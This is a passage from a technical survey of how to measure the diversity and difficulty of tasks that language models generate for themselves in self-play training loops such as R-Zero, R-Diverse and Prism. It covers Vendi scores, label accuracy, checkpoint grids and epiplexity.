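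Two numbers follow directly from the counts. One is the share of cells that contain at least one task. The other is the effective number of cells,

exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of tasks in cell k. The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If all 128 cells hold equal shares, the effective number is 128, and if one cell holds everything, it is 1.

Because the cells stay the same, this method also shows which kinds of question are becoming more or less common. If two iterations each cover 60 cells, the counts show whether they are the same 60. But the cells are coarse. Mishra notes that they often, but not always, match familiar mathematical topics. A proposer could also repeat one question within each cell without lowering the coverage. A question unlike anything in MATH still goes to the nearest cell, so it makes sense to record its distance from that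 cell's center too. Small sets also leave cells empty by chance. If all 128 cells are equally likely, 500 tasks will miss two or three on average, and 100 tasks will miss about 58.

Prism uses the counts as part of the proposer's reward. After each batch it updates the count for every cell,

nₖ ← 0.99 nₖ + 0.01 mₖ

where mₖ is the number of questions from that batch in cell k. A question's basic reward depends on the agreement rate. It peaks at 0.75 and is zero below 0.5 or above 0.9. Prism multiplies this reward by

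1 + 5 exp(−n_c / n̄)

where n_c is the count for the question's cell and n̄ is the average over all cells. The factor is 6 for a cell with a count of zero, about 2.8 for an average one, and about 1.2 for one with three times the average count. A question that is too easy or too hard earns nothing, however rare its cell.

Once a diversity measure is part of the reward, a higher score is weaker evidence that the tasks have become more varied, because the proposer may learn to score well on the particular partition the measure uses. Measuring diversity with a second encoder, or with a partition not used in training, gives a more independent check.

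### Deriving the Vendi score

A partition treats two tasks in one cell as identical and two tasks on either side of a border as unrelated. The Vendi score allows every degree of similarity in between. Friedman and Dieng start with a similarity function k(x, y) that equals 1 when a task is compared with itself. The calculation has four steps:

1. Build the n × n matrix K, whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity k(xᵢ, xⱼ).
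2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.
4. Calculate the entropy of the eigenvalues and exponentiate it:

VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

with 0 ln 0 counted as 0.

We can take the entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n because they can be treated as proportions. They add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, which is n · (1/n) = 1, and none is negative if the similarity function is positive semidefinite, as cosine similarity and the Gaussian kernel are.

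The score is an effective number of distinct tasks. If all n tasks are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If all are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. For two tasks with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a similarity of 0.5 gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75.

Now suppose that tasks on the same topic count as identical (similarity 1) and tasks on different topics as unrelated (similarity 0). Sorted by topic, K consists of square blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A topic with nₖ tasks contributes an nₖ × nₖ block, and after the division each of its entries is 1/n. Multiplying this block by a vector of nₖ ones gives nₖ/n in every position, so nₖ/n is an eigenvalue. The block's other eigenvalues are zero because all of its rows are the same. The nonzero eigenvalues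 of K/n are therefore the topic shares pₖ, and

VS = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

which is the effective number of topics. This is the formula for the effective number of cells in a partition, with topics as the cells.

For the original shares in the four-topic example, the entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.280, and the score is about 3.6. After the shift towards algebra, the entropy is 1.110 and the score is about 3.0. Three equally common topics would also score 3.0, so the topic shares are worth reporting next to the score.

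The score separates the two sets of 1,000 entries that had the same mean pairwise distance. The set with four copied questions scores 3.6, and the one with 1,000 different questions scores about 231.

The calculation takes little compute if the similarity is the cosine between embeddings, because the nonzero eigenvalues of K/n are then the same as those of the much smaller matrix (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which has one row and one column per coordinate. For 8,000 questions and 1,536 coordinates, this matrix is 1,536 × 1,536, while K is 8,000 × 8,000. The score therefore cannot exceed 1,536.

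*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a whole family, based on numbers that ecologists use to describe how many species a habitat effectively has. Apart from order 1, which is the original score, the formula for order q is

VS_q = (Σᵢ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Low orders give rare topics more weight, and high orders depend mainly on the dominant ones. Order 0 counts the nonzero eigenvalues, so it would stay at 4 as probability questions shrank from 10% of the tasks to 1%, then drop to 3 when the last one disappeared.

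### Diversity and drift

Suppose the proposer's mix of topics reverses, so that algebra falls from 40% to 10% and number theory from 30% to 20%, while geometry rises from 20% to 30% and probability from 10% to 40%. The eigenvalues are the same four numbers in a different order, so the Vendi score does not change. The total variation distance between the old and new mixes is ½(0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30) = 0.40.

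| | Original shares | Shift to algebra | Reversed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics present | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Vendi score | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Vendi score, order 2 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Total variation from original | 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The reversal is the larger drift, but only the shift to algebra reduces diversity. The size of a drift therefore does not show whether diversity has risen or fallen.

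Diversity can also fall while the topic shares stay exactly the same. Friedman and Dieng prove that if groups of tasks are unrelated to each other, the score of the combined set is the effective number of groups multiplied by a weighted geometric mean of the scores within the groups:

VS = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ) · Πₖ VSₖ^pₖ

Suppose each of the four topics contains ten effective kinds of question. The whole set then scores about 36. If the algebra questions narrow from ten kinds to two, the score drops to about 19, but the total variation between the topic lists is zero because the topic labels are too coarse to capture this change. With the same similarity function and equal sample sizes, a change in the score beyond sampling noise always means that the underlying distribution has changed. However, the distribution can change without changing the score, as the example of the swapped shares shows.

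### The effect of sample size

Larger samples tend to score higher, even if the proposer has not changed. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the number of independent samples grows. Their argument removes one sample at random from a set of n + 1. The average of the smaller sets' matrices of embedding products, taken over all possible removals, equals the full set's matrix. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of this average matrix, which is the full set's entropy, is at least the average of the smaller sets' entropies.

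The effect is tiny when there are only a few topics. A classical approximation puts the entropy shortfall at (r − 1)/(2n) for r categories and n tasks, which is 0.015 for four topics and 100 tasks, or about 1.5% of the score. The effect can be very large for fine-grained differences. If a frozen proposer draws from 1,000 equally likely types and only tasks of the same type count as similar, the true score is 1,000, but a sample of 500 tasks will score about 365 on average, 2,000 tasks about 750, and 8,000 tasks about 940.

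Farnia and colleagues observed the same pattern in three collections of photographs. With a Gaussian kernel, the scores were still rising at 20,000 images, roughly the most for which they considered exact calculation feasible. Images from generative models scored lower than real ones at every sample size they compared. They suspect this is partly because a finite training set is already less diverse than the distribution it comes from. In support, they found that generators trained on smaller subsets produced less varied images.

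They propose correcting the generator by adding a diversity term to the training objective, steering each new sample away from earlier ones, or weighting existing samples unequally. In one test, reweighting raised the Vendi score of images from the BigGAN model from 886 to 947. None of these methods removes the score's sample-size bias. Reweighting a task set before measuring it would also defeat the purpose of monitoring, because the score would no longer describe what the proposer wrote.

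*Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) finds that the score's convergence depends on the choice of kernel. The score converges with fewer than 10,000 samples if the kernel corresponds to a limited number of coordinates, as cosine similarity between embeddings does. In the paper's experiments, it did not converge with a Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many coordinates. The paper proposes a truncated version of the score as a more achievable target.

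Comparing diversity between iterations, like comparing distances, requires the same number of tasks from each iteration. Averaging the scores over several samples of that size makes the result more stable.

### The effect of the encoder and of malformed tasks

A Vendi score of 40 can't be interpreted without knowing the similarity function used to compute it. With a very narrow Gaussian kernel, nearly every task counts as unique and the score approaches n, while with a very wide one it approaches 1. As with the distances between sets, the kernel width should stay fixed for the whole run.

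The encoder can also change the conclusion. If a text encoder gives the farm and car-park problems a similarity of 0.2, the pair scores 1.96. Skill-aware embeddings, which represent the solution code, would put both the similarity and the score close to 1. Su and colleagues found that an encoder trained to recognize writing style could not track diversity of subject matter. Mean pairwise distance responded weakly to both variety and balance with one encoder for meaning, and reasonably well to both with another. Adding a style encoder may still help detect a narrowing of tone.

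Malformed tasks can raise the score too. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can receive a high score, because each piece of noise resembles nothing else. For example, 1,000 tasks with the original topic shares score 3.6 if tasks on the same topic count as identical. If 100 of them turn into garbled questions, each unlike anything else in the set, the score almost doubles to about 6.9, even though the proposer has become worse at writing questions.

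A quality check can test whether added variety comes from bad questions. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary R-Zero with a version that blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch. They had GPT-4.1-mini label every admitted question as well-posed or ill-posed, then recalculated the Vendi score on the well-posed ones. The modified version still scored higher. With the larger of their two models, it had 1,112 well-posed questions against 465 for ordinary R-Zero, so sample size could explain some of the gap in scores unless the scoring used equal numbers. With the smaller model, the counts were closer, at 925 and 850, and the gap in scores was wider, which is more convincing evidence that the variety was real.

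### Batch, iteration and history

Diversity also depends on which tasks go into the calculation. Measured within a batch, it shows whether the questions in one training step repeat each other. Measured within an iteration, it covers either all the tasks the proposer wrote in that round or only those the gate admitted. Measured over the whole history, it shows how wide a range of tasks the proposer has produced since training began.

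Dineen and colleagues measure the last of these with a cumulative Vendi score. For iteration N, they pool the questions from iterations 1 to N, draw 2,000 of them, embed these and calculate the Vendi score:

CV_N = VS(2,000 questions drawn from iterations 1 to N)

The fixed number is important, because the score of the full pool would tend to rise just because the pool grows.

A proposer can have a low diversity score in each iteration but a much higher cumulative score. The cycling proposer from earlier writes only algebra in one iteration, only geometry in the next and only number theory in the third, then starts again. If tasks on the same topic count as identical, it scores 1 in every iteration. Its cumulative score rises from 1 to 2 to 3 over the first three iterations, then falls to 2.8 in the fourth, when algebra returns. By contrast, a proposer that repeats the original four-topic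 mix scores 3.6 both in each iteration and cumulatively.

A flat cumulative score can therefore mean that the proposer is recycling a few questions or that it covered a wide range from the start. The level of the score and the novelty rate help to tell these cases apart. The cumulative score also responds slowly to late changes. If a proposer writes only algebra for four iterations and only geometry in the fifth, geometry makes up a fifth of the pool and the score is about 1.65. The same change in the second iteration would have raised the score to 2.

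R-Zero's repetition penalty covers only the current batch, so it cannot prevent the proposer from recycling questions between iterations. If a batch contains ten equally large groups of similar questions, the penalty for each question is 0.1, whether the groups are new or exact copies of those in the previous iteration.

The difficulty reward discourages some recycling, since questions that the solver has mastered earn no reward. But the proposer can keep earning rewards from a familiar template by changing the numbers, and the solver may keep giving conflicting answers to an ambiguous question no matter how often it is repeated. Mishra adds that BLEU does not detect when differently worded questions have the same meaning, so some repetition can go unpenalized even within a batch.

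Preventing recycling requires keeping information from earlier batches. R-Diverse compares new questions with a bank of old ones. Prism carries its cell counts from one iteration into the next, so a cell that was crowded in iteration two still gets a smaller bonus at the start of iteration three. The counts decay slowly. With five batches per iteration, as in R-Zero, old counts would keep about 95% of their weight from one iteration to the next.

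Prism also starts each new proposer from the latest solver, whereas R-Zero continues training the previous proposer. Restarting from the solver is meant to stop the proposer's tendencies from building up over repeated rounds of training, but it makes the measurements harder to interpret. A diversity score can't show whether a change in the tasks between two Prism iterations came from the coverage reward, the solver's training or the new starting point.

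## Measuring difficulty when the solver is also changing

A question is only hard or easy for a particular solver, and in a self-training loop the questions and the solver change together. If the average score on each new task set stays near 50% for five iterations, the tasks may not have changed, or they may have become harder as fast as the solver improved. Telling these cases apart requires a clear definition of the score and a way to hold either the tasks or the solver fixed.

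### Pass rate and agreement rate

The pass rate is the share of a solver's attempts that are correct, and the agreement rate is the share that give its most common answer. The pass rate cannot exceed the agreement rate, because the most common answer occurs at least as often as the correct one. A low agreement rate therefore means a low pass rate, but the pass rate can be high or low when the agreement rate is high. Huang and colleagues call R-Zero's agreement rate "empirical accuracy", which makes the two scores easy to confuse.

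For example, a question might ask for the overall change in a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The correct answer is a fall of 4%, but "no change" is tempting. If nine of ten attempts give "no change" and one gives the correct answer, the agreement rate is 0.9 and the pass rate is 0.1. R-Zero's gate would reject this question as too easy, although the solver nearly always gets it wrong.

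Low agreement has a different ambiguity, since it can mean that a question is hard or that it is badly posed. Take the question "A right-angled triangle has sides of length 3 and 4. How long is the third side?" The answer is 5 if the given sides are the two short ones, and √7 if 4 is the longest side. A solver that understands triangles perfectly may split its answers evenly between the two, which gives the proposer the maximum reward. A well-posed question that the solver gets right half the time can have the same agreement rate.

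The full list of answers helps to tell these cases apart. Two answers that are about equally common suggest that the question can be read in two ways, while one common answer and a scatter of others suggests mistakes in the working. But a common misconception can also produce two large groups. Testing later solvers provides more evidence, because a hard but valid question should become easier as the solver improves, while an ambiguous one may keep getting split answers.

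The agreement rate also depends on how many answers are plausible. On a yes-or-no question, it cannot fall below one half. If the solver guesses at random, the agreement rate over ten attempts averages 0.62, and R-Zero's gate admits the question 89% of the time, with a label that is correct only half the time.

Filtering by agreement still seems better than not filtering. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics benchmarks and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general ones. But the filter removes easy questions as well as confusing ones, so this comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from rejecting badly posed questions.

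### Label accuracy in R-Zero

Huang and colleagues tested how often R-Zero's majority vote gave the correct label. They sampled 200 questions from each of the first three iterations of a run with a 4-billion-parameter model, had GPT-4o answer them, and treated its answers as correct. In a separate analysis, they used Gemini as the reference and included a fourth iteration.

| Iteration | Label accuracy, GPT-4o as reference | Label accuracy, Gemini as reference |
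|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | – | 42.2% |

With 200 questions per iteration, the drop from 79% to 63% is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop could not have shown up in the agreement rate, because the gate keeps that rate between 0.3 and 0.7 however many labels are wrong.

The level of accuracy is much less certain than the direction of its change. Accuracy measured against the two references differs by 8 to 14 percentage points, and neither reference is guaranteed to be correct. GPT-4o probably also makes more mistakes on harder questions, and a badly posed question has no correct answer. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from the reference model.

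Label accuracy was even lower when one model played both roles. With Gemini as the reference, it fell from 63.4% in the first iteration to 32.6% in the third. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

Falling label accuracy also doesn't predict when training will start to hurt performance. A 0.6-billion-parameter model reached its best benchmark score in the first iteration, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the third iteration, when 48.8% of its labels were correct. These results don't support using a fixed accuracy threshold to warn of a decline.

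### Histograms and sampling noise

An average pass rate of 0.5 can come from very different task sets. The solver may get every task right half the time, or it may always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. With GRPO, the solver can learn only from the first set, because when all attempts at a task succeed or all fail, none is better than the group's average.

A histogram of pass rates shows the difference. The table gives the expected result of ten attempts per task for three sets with the same average:

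| True pass rates in the set | 0–2 correct | 3–7 correct | 8–10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at 0.5 | 5% | 89% | 5% |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The middle row also shows how noisy ten attempts are. None of its tasks has a true pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7, yet about a third land in that band. If the attempts are independent, the number of correct answers on a task with a true rate of 0.8 follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of seven or fewer is

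1 − P(8) − P(9) − P(10) = 1 − 0.302 − 0.268 − 0.107 ≈ 0.32

If a solver's true success rate on a task is 0.8, its measured rate over 10 attempts will fall in the 0.3 to 0.7 band about 32% of the time. With 100 attempts, the figure would be about 1%.

Noise makes the histogram wider than the true spread of difficulty. For pass rates, a simple correction is

variance of true rates ≈ variance of measured rates − average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1)

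where p̂ is here the measured pass rate of a task and m is the number of attempts. If every task has a true rate of 0.5, ten attempts give measured rates with a variance of about 0.025. The correction is also about 0.025, which leaves a true variance of zero. Agreement rates need a different correction, because taking the most common answer pushes them upwards.

Selection also distorts the measured difficulty of admitted tasks. Tasks with a true rate of 0.8 that pass the gate average only 0.65 in the gate's ten attempts. Ten new attempts by the same solver would average 0.8, so comparing the gate's figures with a test after training would show a gain of 15 percentage points even if the solver had learned nothing. Estimating the difficulty of an admitted set therefore requires fresh attempts, made before training. A random sample of a few hundred tasks with many attempts each is enough, and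 takes far less compute than extra attempts at all 8,000 questions.

### A grid of checkpoints and task sets

Holding either the solver or the tasks fixed requires saving a copy of the solver, called a checkpoint, and a sample of the tasks from each iteration. Every checkpoint then attempts every sample. Comparing one checkpoint's results across samples shows how the tasks have changed, and comparing different checkpoints' results on one sample shows how the solver has changed.

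Li and colleagues published such a grid for R-Diverse, with 200 questions per iteration and GPT-4o's answers as the reference. Each entry is a pass rate in percent. Bold marks the solver the proposer targeted when writing the questions, always the one from the previous iteration.

| Tasks from | Base model | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | **47.5** | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
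| Iteration 2 | 44.0 | **50.5** | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Iteration 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | **49.5** | 51.5 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Iteration 4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | **48.0** | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Iteration 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 | **47.0** | 50.5 |

The bold entries stay between 47.0% and 50.5%, but the rest of the grid shows two large changes that nearly cancel out. A log of only the bold entries would miss both. Solver 1 passes 55.0% of the iteration-1 tasks but only 41.0% of the iteration-5 tasks, so the tasks became harder. On the iteration-5 tasks, the pass rate rises from 39.0% for the base model to 50.5% for solver 5, so the solver improved. The pass rate falls by 13 percentage points from the first task set to the last, averaged over all six checkpoints, and rises by 11 points from the base model to the last solver, averaged over all five task sets.

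Individual entries are less reliable. With 200 questions and assuming one attempt per question, each entry has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A comparison between two task sets has a standard error of about 5 points because the questions differ. The base model's slightly better result on iteration 3 than on iteration 2 is therefore little evidence that the iteration 3 questions are easier. Comparisons within a row are more precise because every solver attempts the same questions.

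The grid also provides weak evidence that the gains from each round of training only partly transfer to tasks from other iterations. Training on an iteration's tasks raised the pass rate by an average of 4.0 points on that iteration's sample and 1.8 points on the other samples. The solver may be partly learning the current style of question, but the noise is too large to be sure.

R-Zero's smaller grid shows a similar rise in difficulty. Its first solver passed 59.0%, 53.0% and 47.0% of the questions from the first three iterations.

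Filling in R-Diverse's grid takes 6,000 answers with one attempt per question. R-Zero's gate already uses 80,000 answers in a single iteration, so the extra work is small. If there are too many checkpoints for a full grid, one early and one late solver can attempt every task set. Using a single fixed solver is riskier, because once it fails nearly every task, its score can't show further increases in difficulty.

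### How fast difficulty should rise

The grid measures how quickly tasks become harder, but not whether that pace is good for learning. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical answer for a simpler loop. In each round, the solver attempts n questions, an outside check keeps the correct answers, and the solver trains to reproduce them. The tasks come from a fixed set of difficulty levels, with no proposer.

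Their analysis gives a lower bound on the solver's next pass rate. Leaving out two small correction terms, a solver with pass rate x will, with high probability, have a pass rate of at least

F(x) = 1 − k/√x

after the next round, where k shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A better solver produces more correct answers, which gives it more data to train on and raises the bound for the following round.

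When k = 0.2 and the starting pass rate is 0.5, the guaranteed values rise to 0.72, 0.76 and 0.77, then level off. From 0.04 the bound is zero, because so few answers are correct that the solver has almost nothing to learn from. From 0.9 the bound is 0.79, which is below the starting point, so improvement is not guaranteed. Steady improvement is guaranteed only between about 0.04 and 0.77. Four times as many questions would halve k and widen this range to about 0.01 to 0.89.

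Experiments with real models broadly fit this picture. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a small Llama model fell from 3.0% to 2.7% after three rounds, while the much larger Qwen3-32B rose from 38.6% to 43.8%. On a set of easy problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7%, while the small Llama model rose from 18.9% to 36.1%. The number of questions per round also mattered, as Qwen3-8B lost 4 points on GSM8K with 600 and gained 3 with 2,400.

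For an easy-to-hard curriculum, the theory describes the gap between neighboring levels with an exponent β′. For every solver close to the starting model,

(pass rate on level i) / (pass rate on level i + 1) ≥ ((i + 1)/i)^β′

A second exponent, β, gives the corresponding upper limit. One solver follows a curriculum that moves up one level per round, and the comparison solver trains on an equal mixture of all levels in every round.

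The theory predicts that the curriculum helps most when β′ is moderate. If the levels are almost equally hard, their order makes little difference. If the gaps are too large, a solver that has trained on one level gets too few correct answers on the next. As the gaps grow, the number of questions needed to guarantee an advantage over the mixture first falls, then rises without limit. The curriculum also needs more questions if the gaps are less predictable in size, meaning that β is much larger than β′.

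In an experiment with shortest-path problems on graphs, the curriculum's advantage was usually largest for β′ between 0.2 and 0.5. At these values, the pass rate drops by roughly 13% to 29% of its value from the first level to the second, and by 8% to 18% from the second to the third, so a solver that passes 60% of the first level would pass 42% to 52% of the second. With β′ at 0.25, the curriculum began to beat the mixture at about 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

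A second experiment used ten types of problem from the DeepMind Mathematics collection, which comes in easy, medium and hard versions. Liu, Dong and colleagues varied the training from an equal mixture of the three levels to a strict sequence from easy to hard. A schedule between these extremes worked best for nine of the ten types. For four types, the strict sequence did worse than the mixture, by up to 6.6 percentage points. These results support a moderate pace, but several of the differences are no larger than their standard errors. The experiment also excluded problem types where the levels were too similar or where the schedule made little difference.

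The same exponent can be calculated for the self-play grids. Solver 1's drop from 55.0% to 41.0% over R-Diverse's five task sets gives an exponent of about 0.18 (standard error about 0.07). R-Zero's drop from 59.0% to 47.0% over three task sets gives about 0.21. Both are close to the lower end of the range that worked best for shortest paths.

The comparison is loose because the theory assumes correct labels and fixed levels, whereas both self-play systems label questions by majority vote. R-Zero's benchmark scores fell after the third iteration, while R-Diverse's kept rising through the fifth. The similar pace at which difficulty changed in the early iterations therefore did not indicate that the runs would diverge.

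### Learnable structure

Difficulty also doesn't show how much a solver can learn from a task. Predicting the output of a good random number generator without its seed is extremely hard, but practice will not help. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that separates structure a learner can pick up from randomness it cannot predict.

The measure starts from data compression. To send a dataset to someone else, one can first send a program P that predicts the data, then send whatever the program fails to predict. For a dataset X and a limit T on computing time, let P* be the program that minimizes the expected total length in bits,

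|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among all programs that run within the limit. The length of this program, |P*|, is the epiplexity. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which counts what still looks random to a learner with that much computing power. Repetitive data scores low on both. Random data has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict it better than a very short one that assigns every outcome the same probability.

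Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with rows of 64 black or white cells that change according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. With one rule, the models learned quickly, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. With another, they made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was close to zero. With a third, they improved slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are almost equally simple, so the difference comes from what a limited learner can discover in the results.

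Searching through all possible programs is impossible, so in practice a neural network serves as the learner. Prequential coding estimates how much the network has absorbed. Before training on each batch, the network predicts it, and its loss is recorded as the number of bits needed to correct the prediction. The network then trains on that batch and moves on to the next. With Zᵢ for batch i, Pᵢ for the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M for the final network, the estimate is

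Σᵢ ( log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) )

This is approximately the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the losses on five batches of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) are 3.0, 2.2, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5 bits per token. If the final network's loss is 1.5 on every batch, the estimate is 1,000 × (1.5 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0) = 2,600 bits. If the loss stays at 3.0 throughout, the estimate is zero.

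Finzi and colleagues describe this method as useful but not rigorous. Both terms in the difference are only upper limits on the true code lengths, so the difference is not a limit in either direction. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the resulting program runs within the time limit. They offer a stricter method, in which a student network learns from data generated by a teacher network, but it usually takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method typically gives estimates several times larger than the stricter one. The two mostly rank similar datasets in the same order, though this is not guaranteed.

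Liu, Qi and colleagues applied the simpler method to Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task. They collected tasks from three proposers and used them to train solvers with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Tasks from stronger proposers had higher epiplexity. The strongest proposer, Qwen3 4B, was also the smallest, so proposer size alone does not explain the difference. As solvers became larger, the measured epiplexity first rose and then fell, so a solver's size can change the score even when the tasks are identical. Liu, Qi and colleagues suggest that the largest solvers memorized the data instead of learning its structure.

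Their second experiment followed a 3-billion-parameter model through nine iterations of self-play. The estimates, in thousands of bits, were:

| Iteration | Reconstruct the program | Find an input | Predict the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 146.2 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 49.4 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 458.9 | 49.2 | 148.9 |
| 4 | 459.6 | 162.5 | 157.4 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 76.7 | 177.6 | 45.2 |
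| 7 | 462.1 | 181.3 | 151.7 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 183.3 | 151.8 |
| 9 | 474.3 | 49.2 | 160.0 |

The solver's reward rose for all three kinds of task over the same period. Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that a rising reward can hide unstable task generation and that self-play without further safeguards does not steadily produce more learnable information.

The estimates warrant a more cautious reading because in each column they jump between two narrow ranges, such as about 76 and about 460 for reconstructing programs. Gradual changes in the tasks would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but the estimation procedure might. Because the datasets were small, the solver trained on each one several times, and the estimate came from whichever pass gave the shortest total description length. The estimated epiplexity rises with every pass, partly because the solver starts to memorize individual tasks.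 If two passes give almost the same total description length, a tiny change in the data could switch the choice between them and change the estimate several-fold. Recording the chosen pass next to each estimate would show whether this happened.

Comparisons between iterations also need the same starting network and the same number of tokens, because epiplexity depends on the learner and usually grows with the amount of data. Even a reliable increase in epiplexity would not show that the tasks were useful. Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity measures structure whether or not it matters for any particular purpose, and Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend using it alongside task accuracy.

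## What the measures recorded in self-play training runs

Several groups have applied these measures to training runs, mostly of R-Zero and its variants. Some results are observations, such as a diversity score that levels off after the first iteration. Others come from interventions, in which researchers changed part of the loop and compared the outcome with an unchanged run. Only interventions can show whether changing the tasks makes the solver better or worse, because observations show only which quantities moved together.

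### The design of the vocabulary-dropout study

The most detailed record comes from Dineen and colleagues. Their method, vocabulary dropout, blocks a new random set of tokens for each batch, so the proposer can't use them to write questions. Each token stays available with probability α, so at α = 0.75 the proposer loses about a quarter of its vocabulary. The method never blocks tokens that the format requires, such as the tags around a question. Any fixed template will often be missing some of its words, which should stop the proposer from settling on one.

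Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B) trained for five iterations, and each main configuration ran three times. The proposer and solver started from the same base model, and only the proposer had tokens removed from its vocabulary. The comparisons were a baseline with the full vocabulary and two existing methods, KL-Cov and Clip-Cov, which slow the loss of randomness in the proposer's output. Another test raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At temperatures of 1.5 or above, the proposer could no longer fill a batch with valid questions.

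The baseline differs slightly from the original R-Zero. Its solver earns a reward for matching the proposer's stated answer, rather than the majority vote used in R-Zero. Its proposer earns no difficulty reward for a question whose agreement rate is outside 0.3 to 0.7.

Dineen and colleagues recorded the novelty rate (with a cosine distance threshold of 0.3) and policy entropy, in addition to Self-BLEU, the Vendi score and epiplexity. Policy entropy is the average randomness of the proposer's choice of the next token. It is low when the proposer nearly always continues in the same way.

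### Easier questions in the baseline

In the baseline, policy entropy, Vendi score and epiplexity changed between iterations 1 and 2 and then stayed roughly level. Self-BLEU and the novelty rate were flat throughout, so anyone who logged only those two would have missed the change.

The clearest jump was in what the paper calls "mean difficulty", which rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model. This appears to be the average agreement rate, since Dineen and colleagues compare it with 0.7, the gate's upper limit on agreement. Higher values therefore mean easier questions, despite the name.

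Other results support this reading. In the last iteration, only 11.8% of the 4B baseline's questions and 6.4% of the 8B baseline's fell in the range from 0.3 to 0.7. One of the 8B baseline's questions was how many batches of cookies Sarah must bake to get 60 if each batch uses five trays of 12. One passage in the paper suggests otherwise. It describes questions on which all ten solver answers agree but contradict the proposer's wrong answer, and claims that these earn the maximum reward, but they would earn nothing under the paper's own reward formula.

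Dineen and colleagues attribute the early stagnation to the proposer settling on narrow templates that reliably cause solver errors or disagreement. That explanation doesn't fit well with an average agreement of 0.86 or 0.92. Another possibility is that the difficulty reward had mostly disappeared. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of outputs, which here contains four. If each question has a 6.4% chance of landing in the rewarded range, all four miss it about 77% of the time, and the group then provides no information about difficulty. The repetition penalty would still have some effect, but little would push the proposer back towards harder questions. A log of the proposer's rewards could test this explanation.

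The proposer's answers also became less reliable. GPT-4.1-mini solved the questions independently, and its answers matched 81.4% of the 8B baseline's in iteration 1, 45.5% in iteration 2 and 38.0% in iteration 5. In one question, Sophie buys 126 seeds and plants 34 on Saturday and 58 on Sunday. The proposer gave 92 as the number left because it subtracted only Saturday's seeds.

### How vocabulary dropout changed the tasks

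With α at 0.75, Self-BLEU was about half the baseline's, the novelty rate was 1.5 to 2 times as high, and epiplexity was about 35% higher. Blocking words changes the wording directly, which almost guarantees a lower Self-BLEU. The epiplexity estimate came from a model trained to predict the questions' text, so it includes patterns of wording as well as mathematical structure. The mean pairwise distance, measured with a separate encoder, rose by only 4% at 4B and 6% at 8B.

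The cumulative Vendi scores, which pool the questions from all iterations so far, show when the extra variety appeared. Dineen and colleagues also tested the mask in one phase at a time, either while the proposer trained or while it wrote questions for the solver.

| Model | Mask on the proposer | Iteration 1 | Iterations 1–5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 44.6 | 52.1 | 7.5 |
| 4B | Training only | 46.1 | 55.7 | 9.6 |
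| 4B | Writing only | 59.7 | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| 4B | Both | 61.5 | 70.2 | 8.7 |
| 8B | None | 40.0 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| 8B | Training only | 41.9 | 46.1 | 4.2 |
| 8B | Writing only | 52.9 | 55.5 | 2.6 |
| 8B | Both | 51.1 | 57.2 | 6.1 |

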